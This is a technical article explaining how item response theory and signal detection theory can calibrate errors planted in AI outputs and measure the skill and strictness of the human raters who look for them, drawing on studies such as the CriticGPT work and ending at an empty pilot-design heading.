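# Using item response theory to calibrate planted errors and measure the raters who look for them

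## What a catch rate hides and what item response theory measures

A planted error is a flaw that an experimenter inserts into an AI system's output, such as a bug in a program or a wrong figure in a summary, before giving that output to a reviewer. Because the experimenter knows where the flaw is and what is wrong with it, they can check whether the reviewer found it. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that grew out of educational testing in the 1950s. It treats each exam answer as the result of the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates the two separately. Researchers who apply it to planted errors treat the errors as the questions and the reviewers as the students.

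A reviewer who looks for planted errors is usually called a rater. A rater catches an error when their report identifies it, and the catch rate is the share of chances that result in a catch. Most studies with planted errors report this rate, but it is hard to interpret because a rate of 60% could come from good raters looking for hard errors or weak raters looking for easy ones.

### Why researchers plant errors

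Companies train AI models partly on human judgments of their output. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists several uses of such data, including examples for fine-tuning, preferences for reinforcement learning and material for training AI models to act as judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers from a model, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If a rater overlooks a mistake in an answer, training may favour similar answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's remaining mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate, and can be hard for the people comparing its answers to spot.

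A developer cannot measure how often raters miss flaws simply by counting misses, because the data don't show a natural flaw that every rater misses. The flawed answer gets a good mark, just as a sound answer would.

A second rater catches fewer of the first rater's misses than one might hope. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports a test on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had marked "flawless". When an AI critic claimed to have found a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater marked a "flawless" answer down that far only 6% of the time. The two rates are hard to compare because the critic's complaints determined which answers went into the first group,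 and OpenAI concedes that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading a wrong critique. But some of the gap probably comes from real flaws that two raters in a row would have missed without a critique.

Another option is to judge raters by how often their corrections survive, meaning that no other reviewer overturns them. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, did this for 483 bookkeepers who checked the output of an AI accounting system. They also built a profile of expertise from speed, consistency and how rarely people revised their own decisions. Among the reviewers who rarely revised, the group whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time had a higher average profile score (76.2) than the group whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time (70.1). Confident, fast work is evidently a poor measure of skill. But the survival rate doesn't cover the 71% of review events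 in which the bookkeeper confirmed the AI's entry, so it misses any wrong entries they confirmed.

Planting errors closes that hole, because the experimenter knows how many flaws there were to find, including those that nobody found. (A rater who complained about every line would catch them all, which is why experimenters also count false alarms on clean controls, outputs with no planted error.)

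### The CriticGPT study

The work of McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI is the clearest early example of planting errors in AI output and having human raters look for them. Its main purpose was to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code, which required code with known bugs.

Contractors who also produced ratings for training ChatGPT planted the bugs. Each added a subtle bug to a Python answer from ChatGPT, then explained it as if they had just caught it in code review. To keep the bugs from being obvious, McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves.

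A second contractor then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. Other contractors then read each review beside a description of the planted bug and scored, from 1 to 7, whether the review pointed it out. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the review, and nobody scored their own. By this measure, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

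The team read the human reviews to find out why. They attribute most of the shortfall to three causes, from most to least important: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked domain knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some bugs were hard to spot.

That ordering is an informed judgment that no one could have derived from the catch rate. Short reviews and missing knowledge are facts about the raters, while the third cause is a fact about the bugs, and a single percentage mixes them. Diligent experts reviewing very obscure bugs could have the same catch rate as hurried reviewers reviewing ordinary ones, but a developer would have to look for better tools in the first case and pay for longer reviews in the second. The team also replaced the AI critic twice while the contractors were still planting bugs. This changed the standard of "missed by the critic in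 one of three attempts", and later bugs may well have been harder than earlier ones, so catch rates from different months of such a project may not be comparable.

A catch rate on planted bugs also does not directly give the catch rate on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught, and found the planted ones more severe on average and harder for people to see. The natural set was bound to contain easier bugs, since it included only those somebody had already noticed.

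### One catch rate, two explanations

Suppose a company employs specialists and generalists as raters and gives each group its own batch of planted errors. Whoever prepared the batches naturally gave the specialists the harder errors, and both groups caught 60% (an invented figure). The specialists are better raters, but someone who compared only the catch rates would conclude that they are not worth the money. Measuring how much better they are requires a scale that includes both rater skill and error difficulty.

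Item response theory builds that scale from odds. The odds of a catch are the chance of catching the error divided by the chance of missing it, so a rater with a 60% chance has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit, which is also the name of the unit. A chance of 50% corresponds to 0 logits, 60% to about 0.4, 80% to about 1.4 and 20% to about −1.4. The same change in percentage points can be a different change in logits. Going from 50% to 59% adds less than 0.4 logits, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, because the odds rise from 9 to 99.

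The simplest of the models carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the Rasch model the logit of a catch is the rater's ability minus the error's difficulty. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give the general formula, which for planted errors reads:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that the rater catches the error. Ability, θ (theta), refers only to the rater's skill at catching errors. Difficulty, b, is the ability at which a rater has a 50% chance of catching the error, ignoring lucky guesses and lapses of attention. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts logits back into a probability.

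Suppose the specialists have an ability of 1.0 and their errors a difficulty of 0.6, while the generalists have an ability of −0.5 and their errors a difficulty of −0.9. Ability minus difficulty is 0.4 for both groups, so both have an expected catch rate of σ(0.4), or about 60%. The table, again with invented values, also shows how each group would do on the other's batch.

| | Harder batch (b = 0.6) | Easier batch (b = −0.9) |
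|---|---|---|
| Specialists (θ = 1.0) | 60% | 87% |
| Generalists (θ = −0.5) | 25% | 60% |

The company has seen only the two cells that contain 60%. Specialists and generalists differ in ability by 1.5 logits, so a specialist's odds of catching any given error are about four and a half times a generalist's.

The same problem makes published catch rates hard to compare across studies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. The comparison between systems within each study is fair because they all faced the same errors, but the similar numbers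 across the two studies mean very little. The second study grades its errors from subtle to blatant, and detection mostly rises as the errors become more blatant, but no common scale connects those grades to Litvak's errors.

### Reading the curve

The probability of catching a particular error follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against rater ability. Take an error of difficulty 0.6 in the Rasch model. A rater whose ability equals that difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance is 27% for a rater one logit below the difficulty and 73% for a rater one logit above. It is about 5% at three logits below and about 95% at three logits above. Most of the change happens within a logit or two of the difficulty, so this error helps distinguish a middling rater from a good one but is of little use for distinguishing a good one from a superb one.

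In the Rasch model every error has a curve of the same shape, and difficulty only slides it left or right. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, also lets the steepness vary:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new term, a, is the error's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a catch rises with ability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) credits this form to Birnbaum's 1968 work. With a = 1 it reduces to the Rasch formula. If only the discrimination changes in the invented company's harder batch, the specialists catch 69% and the generalists 10% at a = 2, compared with 55% and 37% at a = 0.5. A misused function in an obscure library might have high discrimination, because people who know the library see the problem at once and others have almost no chance. Two swapped digits in a long table might have low discrimination, if finding them is largely luck.

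A rater's ability estimate depends on the choice of model. Under the Rasch model, raters who reviewed the same errors and caught the same number receive the same estimate, whichever errors they caught. Under the 2PL, catching an error with higher discrimination counts for more. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination.

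Fitting either model to the CriticGPT study's data could have separated the difficulty of the bugs from the skill of the reviewers. It could not have shown whether reviewers missed bugs because their reviews were short or because they lacked knowledge. Both affect θ, so a careless expert and a careful novice may get the same value.

### What the separation requires

No software could recover the 1.5-logit gap from the invented company's records. Adding 1.5 to both the generalists' ability and the difficulty of their errors leaves every predicted catch rate unchanged but makes the two groups look identical. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes the same freedom in its own model, whose whole scale can be shifted or stretched without changing any prediction. This is harmless for a single connected set of data, where the researcher fixes the zero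 by convention. When two groups of raters have no planted errors in common, each group has its own zero, and their abilities can't be meaningfully compared without a further assumption.

The two groups' results can be linked by having both groups review the same errors. If both review the harder batch, the specialists catch 60% and the generalists 25%. In logits those rates are 0.4 and −1.1, a difference of 1.5. The difference would be the same for a batch of any difficulty, because difficulty shifts both numbers equally. An error used this way is an anchor error. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) did the equivalent with students, using their answers to a pre-test to put those who took AI-written exams and those who took conventional ones on a common scale. For human ratings of AI output, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend that several people, perhaps three to five,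 rate each output. They warn that this is not enough by itself, because the data are still weakly linked if one group of raters scores only items that nobody else scores.

The alternative is to assign errors or raters at random, which the company in the example did not do. If an experimenter randomly assigns errors from one pool to specialists and generalists, both groups get batches of the same difficulty, apart from chance, so a difference in catch rates can be attributed to the raters. Randomly assigning raters to batches instead shows which batch is harder.

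The models above also assume one common skill, so that a rater who is better at catching one error is better, on average, at catching all of them. This assumption can be false. If one programmer knows databases and another knows cryptography, each will find the other's easy bugs hard, and no single value of θ describes either of them. Differences in the domain knowledge that McAleese and colleagues found missing could violate the assumption in this way. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) starts from the one-ability model for AI systems that solve planning problems and reports evidence for two distinct abilities.

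### How far anyone has applied this to human raters of AI output

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit an item response model to human raters' catches of planted errors in AI output. The closest work applies related models to the scores people give.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings from 15 trained raters, who had scored news summaries, most of them machine-written, on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, an extension in which the log-odds of receiving a given mark rather than the next one down depend on the quality of the summary, the strictness of the scale and the severity of the rater. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the summarising systems. Cong and colleagues fitted the same kind of model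 to ratings of 1,600 machine summaries by three experts and five crowd workers.

These are direct evidence that item response models can be fitted to human judgments of AI output, but not evidence about catching errors. Severity is a tendency to give low marks, and a severe rater may still miss a planted error. In these models, θ describes the summary, and no parameter measures a rater's skill.

Other work is less closely related. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine AI models with human raters, but the material was social media comments written by people. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) separates the grader's skill from the difficulty of the case, as planted errors require, but its graders are AI models. GLAD, a method from 2009, infers the ability of human annotators and the difficulty of items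 together from only a table of their labels, but its purpose is to combine those labels into better ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built a large collection of solutions with expert-annotated flaws, some of them deliberately introduced, but tested AI models on it and reported plain accuracy scores.

Because the pieces exist separately, a team that wants to calibrate planted errors for human raters has to take much of its guidance by analogy from other fields. The most useful are educational testing, fingerprint examination, and airport security, where screeners search X-ray images for planted weapons.

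## Deciding what counts as a catch and choosing a model

The Rasch model and the 2PL are both fitted to a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each rater and a column for each planted error. Someone has to decide what a rater must do to get a one. For example, suppose the experimenter changes a company's revenue in a summary from 14 million to 41 million. One rater rejects the summary because it reads badly, another highlights the sentence about revenue without comment, and a third writes that the figure should be 14 million. All three objected to a summary that contains the error, but only the third clearly found it.

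### Scoring rules

The loosest rule counts any rejection of the output as a catch. It takes almost no effort to apply, and it suits a company that only needs to stop bad outputs. But a rater who rejects half of all outputs at random will catch half the planted errors. A location rule asks the rater to mark the passage that contains the error. This makes lucky catches rarer, since marking one line at random in a forty-line program finds the bug one time in forty. It doesn't work for omissions, because a deleted safety warning leaves no passage to mark. A reason rule, like the one McAleese and colleagues used, asks for an explanation that matches the planted flaw. Luck hardly matters under this rule, but someone must read every explanation, and a rater who sees the error but describes it badly may not get credit.

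Requiring a reviewer to give the right reason sometimes makes little difference to the catch rate. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met them all or broke exactly one. The reviewing model accepted or rejected the recommendation and gave its reason. Of the correct rejections, 98.1% named the criterion that the restaurant broke, so counting only those would have produced almost the same catch rate as counting every rejection. However, the errors were easy, and a customer review that exposed the problem was always on the screen. With harder errors, more of the rejections are likely to be unrelated to the planted flaw.

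A badly chosen rule for what counts as a catch can hide detection altogether. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the system's scores with its reasons and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the system's scores with ones at least two points off, and counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of 80 scores that were about right.

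The experts could also revise their own scores, and did so 21% of the time when they saw a planted error and 17% of the time when they saw a correct score. A revision is poor evidence of a catch, because an expert who recognises that the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change their own. With the two rates so close, anyone who counted revisions as catches would conclude that the experts noticed almost none of the planted errors.

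EduPanel provides direct evidence about people who check AI output. The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than too low (40%). However, the rule for counting a catch did not require a reason, and the experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately, so some of the low agreement ratings may reflect a difference of opinion about the video.

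### Partial catches and "unsure" answers

A rater who writes "the revenue figures look odd" has noticed something but may not know what is wrong. An experimenter can grade such reports on a scale and count those above a cutoff as catches. They should choose the cutoff before seeing the results and write down what a report must mention for each planted error. If they keep the original grades, they can repeat the analysis with another cutoff and see whether the same errors are still hardest to catch.

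The alternative is a model for ordered grades, like those Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted to quality ratings. It gives each error one difficulty for partial credit and a higher one for full credit. This uses more of the information in the grades, but estimating the extra difficulty requires enough partial catches of each error, which a small pilot will rarely produce.

Each possible cut on EduPanel's agreement ratings gives a different catch rate and false alarm rate. Dong and colleagues summarise all the cuts with the area under the curve that these rates trace. The area was 0.77, meaning that a planted error drew lower agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time. This describes the whole group's detection without depending on the cut, but it doesn't produce the ones and zeros that the 2PL needs.

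The way an analyst scores "unsure" answers can change a catch rate substantially. A rater who catches 56 of 100 planted errors, misses 24 and answers "unsure" to 20 has a catch rate of 56% if "unsure" counts as a miss, 76% if it counts as a catch and 70% if the analyst drops those answers. Dropping them is the most tempting option but usually the worst, because a rater could then raise their score by answering "unsure" to everything hard. Leaving the cells blank in item response software has the same effect, because the software treats a blank as an error that the rater never saw.

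A sensible rule is to score an "unsure" answer by what happens to the output in practice. If the answer sends the output to a second reviewer, it acts as a flag and can count as a catch under the any-rejection rule. If the output goes through anyway, the answer is a miss. The same rule has to apply to clean controls, where an "unsure" that counts as a flag is a false alarm.

### When a model grades the catches

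Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so researchers often have an AI model decide which ones match the planted error. The model will overlook some real catches and credit some reports that never mention the error. Let s be the share of real catches that it credits, which is its sensitivity, and f the share of non-catches that it credits by mistake. If the raters really caught a share π of the errors, the share the grader credits is

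p = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With p = 0.60, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, it gives 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61. The grader's two kinds of mistakes nearly cancel here, but not for weak raters. At p = 0.10, the corrected rate is under 0.06, and almost half of the credited catches are false.

The correction adds uncertainty because s and f are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes the error in p as well as the errors in s and f. Suppose the grader has read 500 reports, and people have checked its verdicts on 100 known catches and 100 known non-catches (invented numbers). In the example above, the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either side of 0.61, compared with 4 for the uncorrected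 rate. With a poor grader (s = 0.70, f = 0.40), the same p gives a corrected rate of 0.67, plus or minus 27 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this instability to the denominator, s − f, which magnifies every sampling error when it is small. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten cases of each kind first, then using the remaining checks on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

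These intervals treat the reports as independent, which is optimistic when each rater writes dozens of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers, along with all their comparisons. Its grader judged whether two reviewers had raised similar points, and correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Those pairs came from AI reviews, and the study assumes that the error rates are the same for pairs of human reviews, which it describes as plausible but untested. This is a reason to check a grader for planted errors on reports by the kind of rater under study.

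The quantities p, s and f must also use the same unit of counting. If p is the share of planted errors that raters caught, then s and f must describe decisions about one report and one planted error. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges in production systems, measured sensitivity for whole patterns of failure but needed it for single turns of a conversation, so it offers its corrected rates only as rough illustrations.

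*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) reports good control figures. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, had AI reviewers look for them, and used three AI models from different families to match the reviewers' findings to the defects. To test these graders, he mixed in findings that correctly described a planted defect, along with descriptions of sham defects he had never planted. The graders credited 3,362 of 3,384 planted findings and 26 of 2,256 shams, so s was about 0.993 and f about 0.012. At these values, an observed rate of 0.60 is still 0.60 after correction.

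But the graders' performance on such controls is probably close to a best case. A model wrote the planted findings to match the defects, while real reviewers are vague or half right, and Farrag notes that accuracy on controls is not the same as accuracy on reviewers' own findings. His first grading instructions credited too many shams for one review system, so he tightened the wording on how closely a finding must match. That system was 3.9 points behind a single reviewer under the first version and 7.8 points behind under the second. When he gave two other models 114 of the cases on which the versions disagreed, the models disagreed with each other on 81. Longer reports also gave the graders more to match by accident. Pooling the reports from every stage of one system's review raised the number of credited shams from 11 to 24 out of 282. An experimenter who compares terse raters with wordy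 ones should therefore estimate f separately for each group, as Farrag did for each review condition.

The correction works on a group's rate and can't repair a single one or zero in the table. For an item response model, the grader's errors go into the curve instead:

P(credited) = f + (s − f)σ(a(θ − b))

Even an unskilled rater now gets credit at the rate f, and even a perfect one at no more than the rate s.

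### Telling skill from strictness

Suppose two raters each catch 70% of the planted errors, but one flags 10% of the clean controls and the other flags 50%. Catch rates on the planted errors alone cannot distinguish them, because a catch may come from skill or from strictness, a readiness to object to anything. False alarms on the clean controls show how strict each rater is.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. It assumes that every output gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed outputs give more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The rater flags whatever exceeds their personal threshold. Skill is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

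d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. The rater with few false alarms has a d′ of about 1.81 (0.524 + 1.282), and the other has a d′ of 0.52. A rater who flags clean and flawed outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever their catch rate.

Chen and colleagues found an effect that was barely visible in the catch rate. They varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it had supposedly carried out. Averaged over the five AI reviewers, the catch rate rose only from 99.3% with no such account to 100% with the most elaborate one, while false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. The average d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, so the reviewers had mainly become stricter, although with catch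 rates so close to 100%, the exact d′ depends a good deal on the adjustment that keeps z from becoming infinite. No people reviewed these recommendations, and human raters may react differently. Still, a planted-error study should keep the display identical for every rater, because changing what accompanies an output can change how strictly raters judge it.

The same calculation on EduPanel's published rates gives the experts a d′ of about 1.1 overall, rising from 0.7 for the smallest planted errors to 1.4 for the largest.

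Unfortunately d′ can itself shift with strictness. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to search images once in their normal way and once with a greater readiness to flag. Their d′ fell in the stricter condition, although there is no reason to think they had lost any skill. One explanation is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which spreads out the evidence from bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a variant, d_a, that allows for the unequal spread:

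d_a = √(2/(1 + r²)) × [z(catch rate) − r × z(false alarm rate)]

Here r is the spread for clean images divided by the spread for images with a target, and they suggest 0.5 for X-ray screening. With r at 0.5, the two raters above score 1.47 and 0.66, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. Nobody has established the right r for AI output. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) argue for the same measure in memory research, where a difference in response habits can be mistaken for a difference in memory.

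Strictness also distorts estimates of how difficult the errors are. If one group flags more of everything, it catches planted errors more often, and they look easier for that group. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) concludes that comparisons of item difficulty between groups are invalid when the groups differ in response bias. Raters' responses to a single planted error can't be used to detect this bias, because flagging a planted error is never a false alarm.

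An item response model can handle both difficulties by giving each rater a strictness t as well as an ability:

logit P(flag a planted error) = a(θ − b) + t

logit P(flag a clean control) = t − g

The new value g describes how innocent a control looks, since raters find some sound outputs more suspicious than others. Once the analyst fixes a zero point by convention, the clean controls determine t, and the planted errors then determine θ. With a = 1 and both b and g at zero, the rater with 10% false alarms has a strictness of −2.2 and an ability of 3.0, while the other has a strictness of 0 and an ability of 0.8. Without the controls, both would get an ability of 0.8. The model also gives each error its own difficulty, so it accounts directly for the variation that Sterchi and colleagues suspect of distorting d′.

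This form suits the any-rejection rule, under which a baseless flag earns full credit. Under a reason rule, a baseless flag seldom earns credit, so it is simpler to fit the ordinary 2PL to the catches and report each rater's false alarm rate alongside θ. Analysts don't need special software for the strictness term. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* treats signal detection models as ordinary regressions. In *On Some Applications of Signal Detection Theory in Psychology and Education*, DeCarlo describes a version with item effects for trainee radiologists looking for fractures in ankle X-rays.

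Each rater needs a fair number of controls, because someone with a true false alarm rate of 10% has a 35% chance of flagging none of ten. The controls must also be free of errors. Farrag's reviewers averaged about 18 findings per report that matched no planted defect, and some of these may have been real problems in the documents. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by counting an AI score as correct only if it lay within one point of an adjudicated answer.

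### Choosing the curve

The candidate models are all versions of one formula:

P = l + (u − l)σ(a(θ − b))

The lower limit l is the chance that a rater with no skill gets credit for the error, and the upper limit u is the chance that a rater with unlimited skill does. Setting l to 0 and u to 1 gives the 2PL, and setting a to 1 as well gives the Rasch model. Estimating each extra parameter requires a particular kind of response.

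| Model | What it adds | Data that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | A difficulty for each error | Some catches and some misses for every error |
| 2PL | A discrimination for each error | Raters of clearly different ability on every error |
| Lower limit | Lucky flags | Many attempts by weak raters at hard errors |
| Upper limit | Lapses | Many attempts by strong raters at easy errors |

Estimating the limits takes a lot of data. If the lower limit is 5%, sixty attempts by raters with no real chance of seeing the error will produce about three lucky flags on average, and about one such set in twenty will produce none. Few studies can collect sixty attempts like these for every error, so it is more realistic to use one lower limit for all the errors or to fix it in advance.

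The scoring rule suggests a value for the lower limit. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, interprets this limit as success that comes from the response format rather than the person's ability. On that reading, the limit is the chance of marking the right place at random under a location rule, close to zero under a reason rule, and roughly the false alarm rate under the any-rejection rule. The false alarm rate differs from rater to rater, so a strictness term for each rater describes it better than a lower limit for each error.

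Using both for the same lucky flags would count them twice. They also assume different things about what a rater does. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes the two accounts for memory tests. In threshold models, people either recognise an item or guess, whereas in signal detection models the evidence comes in degrees.

Lapses matter most for the best raters. Under the Rasch model, a rater four logits above an error's difficulty should miss it 1.8% of the time. If raters also skip or skim 5% of what they see, that rises to 6.7%, and fitting a model without an upper limit will underestimate a very good rater's ability because of the extra misses. Since lapses depend more on the rater than on the error, showing every rater a few blatant planted errors can provide a common value for u.

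For a first study, the reason rule with a Rasch model is a sound starting point. The 2PL is worth fitting if the raters differ enough in ability, and the limits can stay fixed unless the data contradict them.

### What changes when the experimenter knows the truth

Researchers who collect labels from crowds face a related problem, but they have no answer key. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a model for estimating both the true category of each item and each rater's accuracy from the raters' agreement. In this model, each rater has a sensitivity, the chance of flagging a flawed item, and a specificity, the chance of passing a sound one, and all items in a category are equally hard.

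GLAD adds item difficulty. The log-odds that an annotator gives the correct label are their ability multiplied by the item's ease, so on a very hard item everybody's accuracy approaches 50%. That makes sense for a forced choice between two labels, but a rater who writes reports on open-ended output will rarely describe a very obscure error by chance, so their catch rate approaches zero, as in the 2PL.

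Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) combine the approaches in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. Each rater has a sensitivity and a specificity, and each item has a difficulty, a discrimination and a lower limit for guessing. They fitted 18 versions to two sets of data. In the first, five dentists had each judged about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. Dawid and Skene's model did not reproduce the pattern of votes, because it predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists were split. Only models with item difficulty passed the checks.

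In the second, nearly 200 online workers each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs. No version reproduced the votes per item well, and Dawid and Skene's model predicted unseen ratings slightly better than the versions that added item difficulty. Many of these workers had done few ratings, and some had answered carelessly. Item parameters helped when the same raters judged every item, but researchers shouldn't count on them in a planted-error study with thin, scattered data.

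Han and colleagues' two values per rater, sensitivity and specificity, carry the same information as ability (θ) and strictness. On the logit scale, with a = 1 and average items, sensitivity and specificity add up to θ. A rater with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity flags 40% of outputs whether or not they contain an error, and has a θ of zero. Han and colleagues call such a rater "spammy".

The experimenter knows where the errors are, which removes the hardest part of these models. Without an answer key, a model fits the data almost as well if every label is reversed and most raters are wrong most of the time, so Han and colleagues need a constraint to rule this out.

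Planting errors also lets the experimenter identify hard errors, the items on which crowd models are least reliable. For illustration, suppose half of all outputs are flawed and five raters each catch 70% of flaws and flag 10% of sound outputs. If all five pass an output, Dawid and Skene's model gives it a 0.4% chance of being flawed. But if the experimenter planted an error in that output, the five passes show that the error is hard to catch.

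The answer key lists only the errors the experimenter planted, and an output used as a clean control may still contain a natural flaw. An analyst who doubts the controls can treat the planted errors as known and use a model like Han's to infer whether each control contains a flaw.

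## Designing the pilot

The pilot is the round of rating that produces the table of catches and misses. Its main purpose is to learn about the errors, because the team can't measure individual raters properly until it knows how hard the errors are. Before the pilot starts, the team has to decide whom to recruit, how many errors to write, which raters see which outputs, and how many outputs should be clean.

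### Which raters to recruit

The pilot should include every rater population that the team will later measure. Suppose the company from the earlier example recruits only specialists, all with an ability of 1.0, and 73% of them catch a certain bug. Under the 2PL, that rate implies only that a(θ − b) is about 1. The bug could have a = 1 and b = 0, a = 2 and b = 0.5, or a = 0.5 and b = −1. Generalists, whose ability is −0.5, would catch the bug 38% of the time if a = 1, 12% if a = 2 and 56% if a = 0.5. The company can't determine which of these rates to expect if it tests only specialists.

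An analyst can estimate discrimination only because real specialists differ in ability. *Adaptive Item Calibration Via A Sequential Two-Stage Design* (Chang, 2012) describes the best mix of people for estimating a test question's difficulty and discrimination together. If guessing plays no part, half the people should have an ability that gives them a 17.6% chance of success on the question, and the other half an ability that gives them an 82.4% chance. With a = 1, those abilities are about 1.5 logits below and above the question's difficulty. A team that recruits only its ten best reviewers, who may well be the easiest to find, will have almost nobody in the lower-ability group.

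An error can also be harder for one group of raters to find than for another of equal ability, which is called differential functioning. For example, nurses may easily spot a wrong drug dose in a medical summary that equally skilled editors miss. A pilot can detect this difference only if it includes both groups.

### How many raters and how many errors

The number of raters per error determines how precisely the pilot measures its difficulty. Suppose n raters of the same known ability review an error whose discrimination is also known, and each has a chance p of catching it. The standard error of their catch rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, which is a × p(1 − p) per logit, converts it into a standard error for the difficulty. If the raters differ in ability, each contributes a separate term:

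standard error of b = 1/√(Σ a²p(1 − p))

The sum runs over the raters who reviewed the error. With 40 raters, a = 1 and a catch rate of 50%, it is 40 × 0.25 = 10, so the standard error is 0.32 logits. The table shows how much the standard error grows for easier errors. Hard errors follow the same pattern, so a catch rate of 3% gives the same values as 97%.

| Catch rate | Standard error with 40 raters | Raters needed for 0.32 |
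|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 63 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 111 |
| 97% | 0.93 | 344 |

The pilot measures difficulty least precisely for very easy and very hard errors, which are also the least useful for telling raters apart. The standard error of the catch rate is smaller at the extremes, at 2.7 percentage points for a 97% catch rate compared with 7.9 for 50%, but the curve is so flat there that 2.7 points correspond to almost a whole logit. There is also a 30% chance that all 40 raters catch an error with a 97% catch rate, and then the data can't limit how easy it might be.

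These figures are a best case, since a real pilot must estimate the raters' abilities from the same responses, and the 2PL needs more raters than the Rasch model.

A team should draft more errors than it needs because some will turn out to be too easy or too hard. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, with similar rates for omissions and factual errors. If these catch rates are typical, a team that tries to make every error subtle will probably end up with many that almost nobody catches, so it should write some easy ones too.

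Reviewing time usually limits the size of the pilot. Sixty errors with 40 raters each require 2,400 reviews. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers typically spent fifty minutes on a piece of code, and at that rate the reviews would take 2,000 hours, not counting any clean controls. Halving the number of raters per error halves the reviewing time but raises the best possible standard error from 0.32 to 0.45. For most teams, using short outputs that take five minutes to review is a better way to save time.

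### Who sees what

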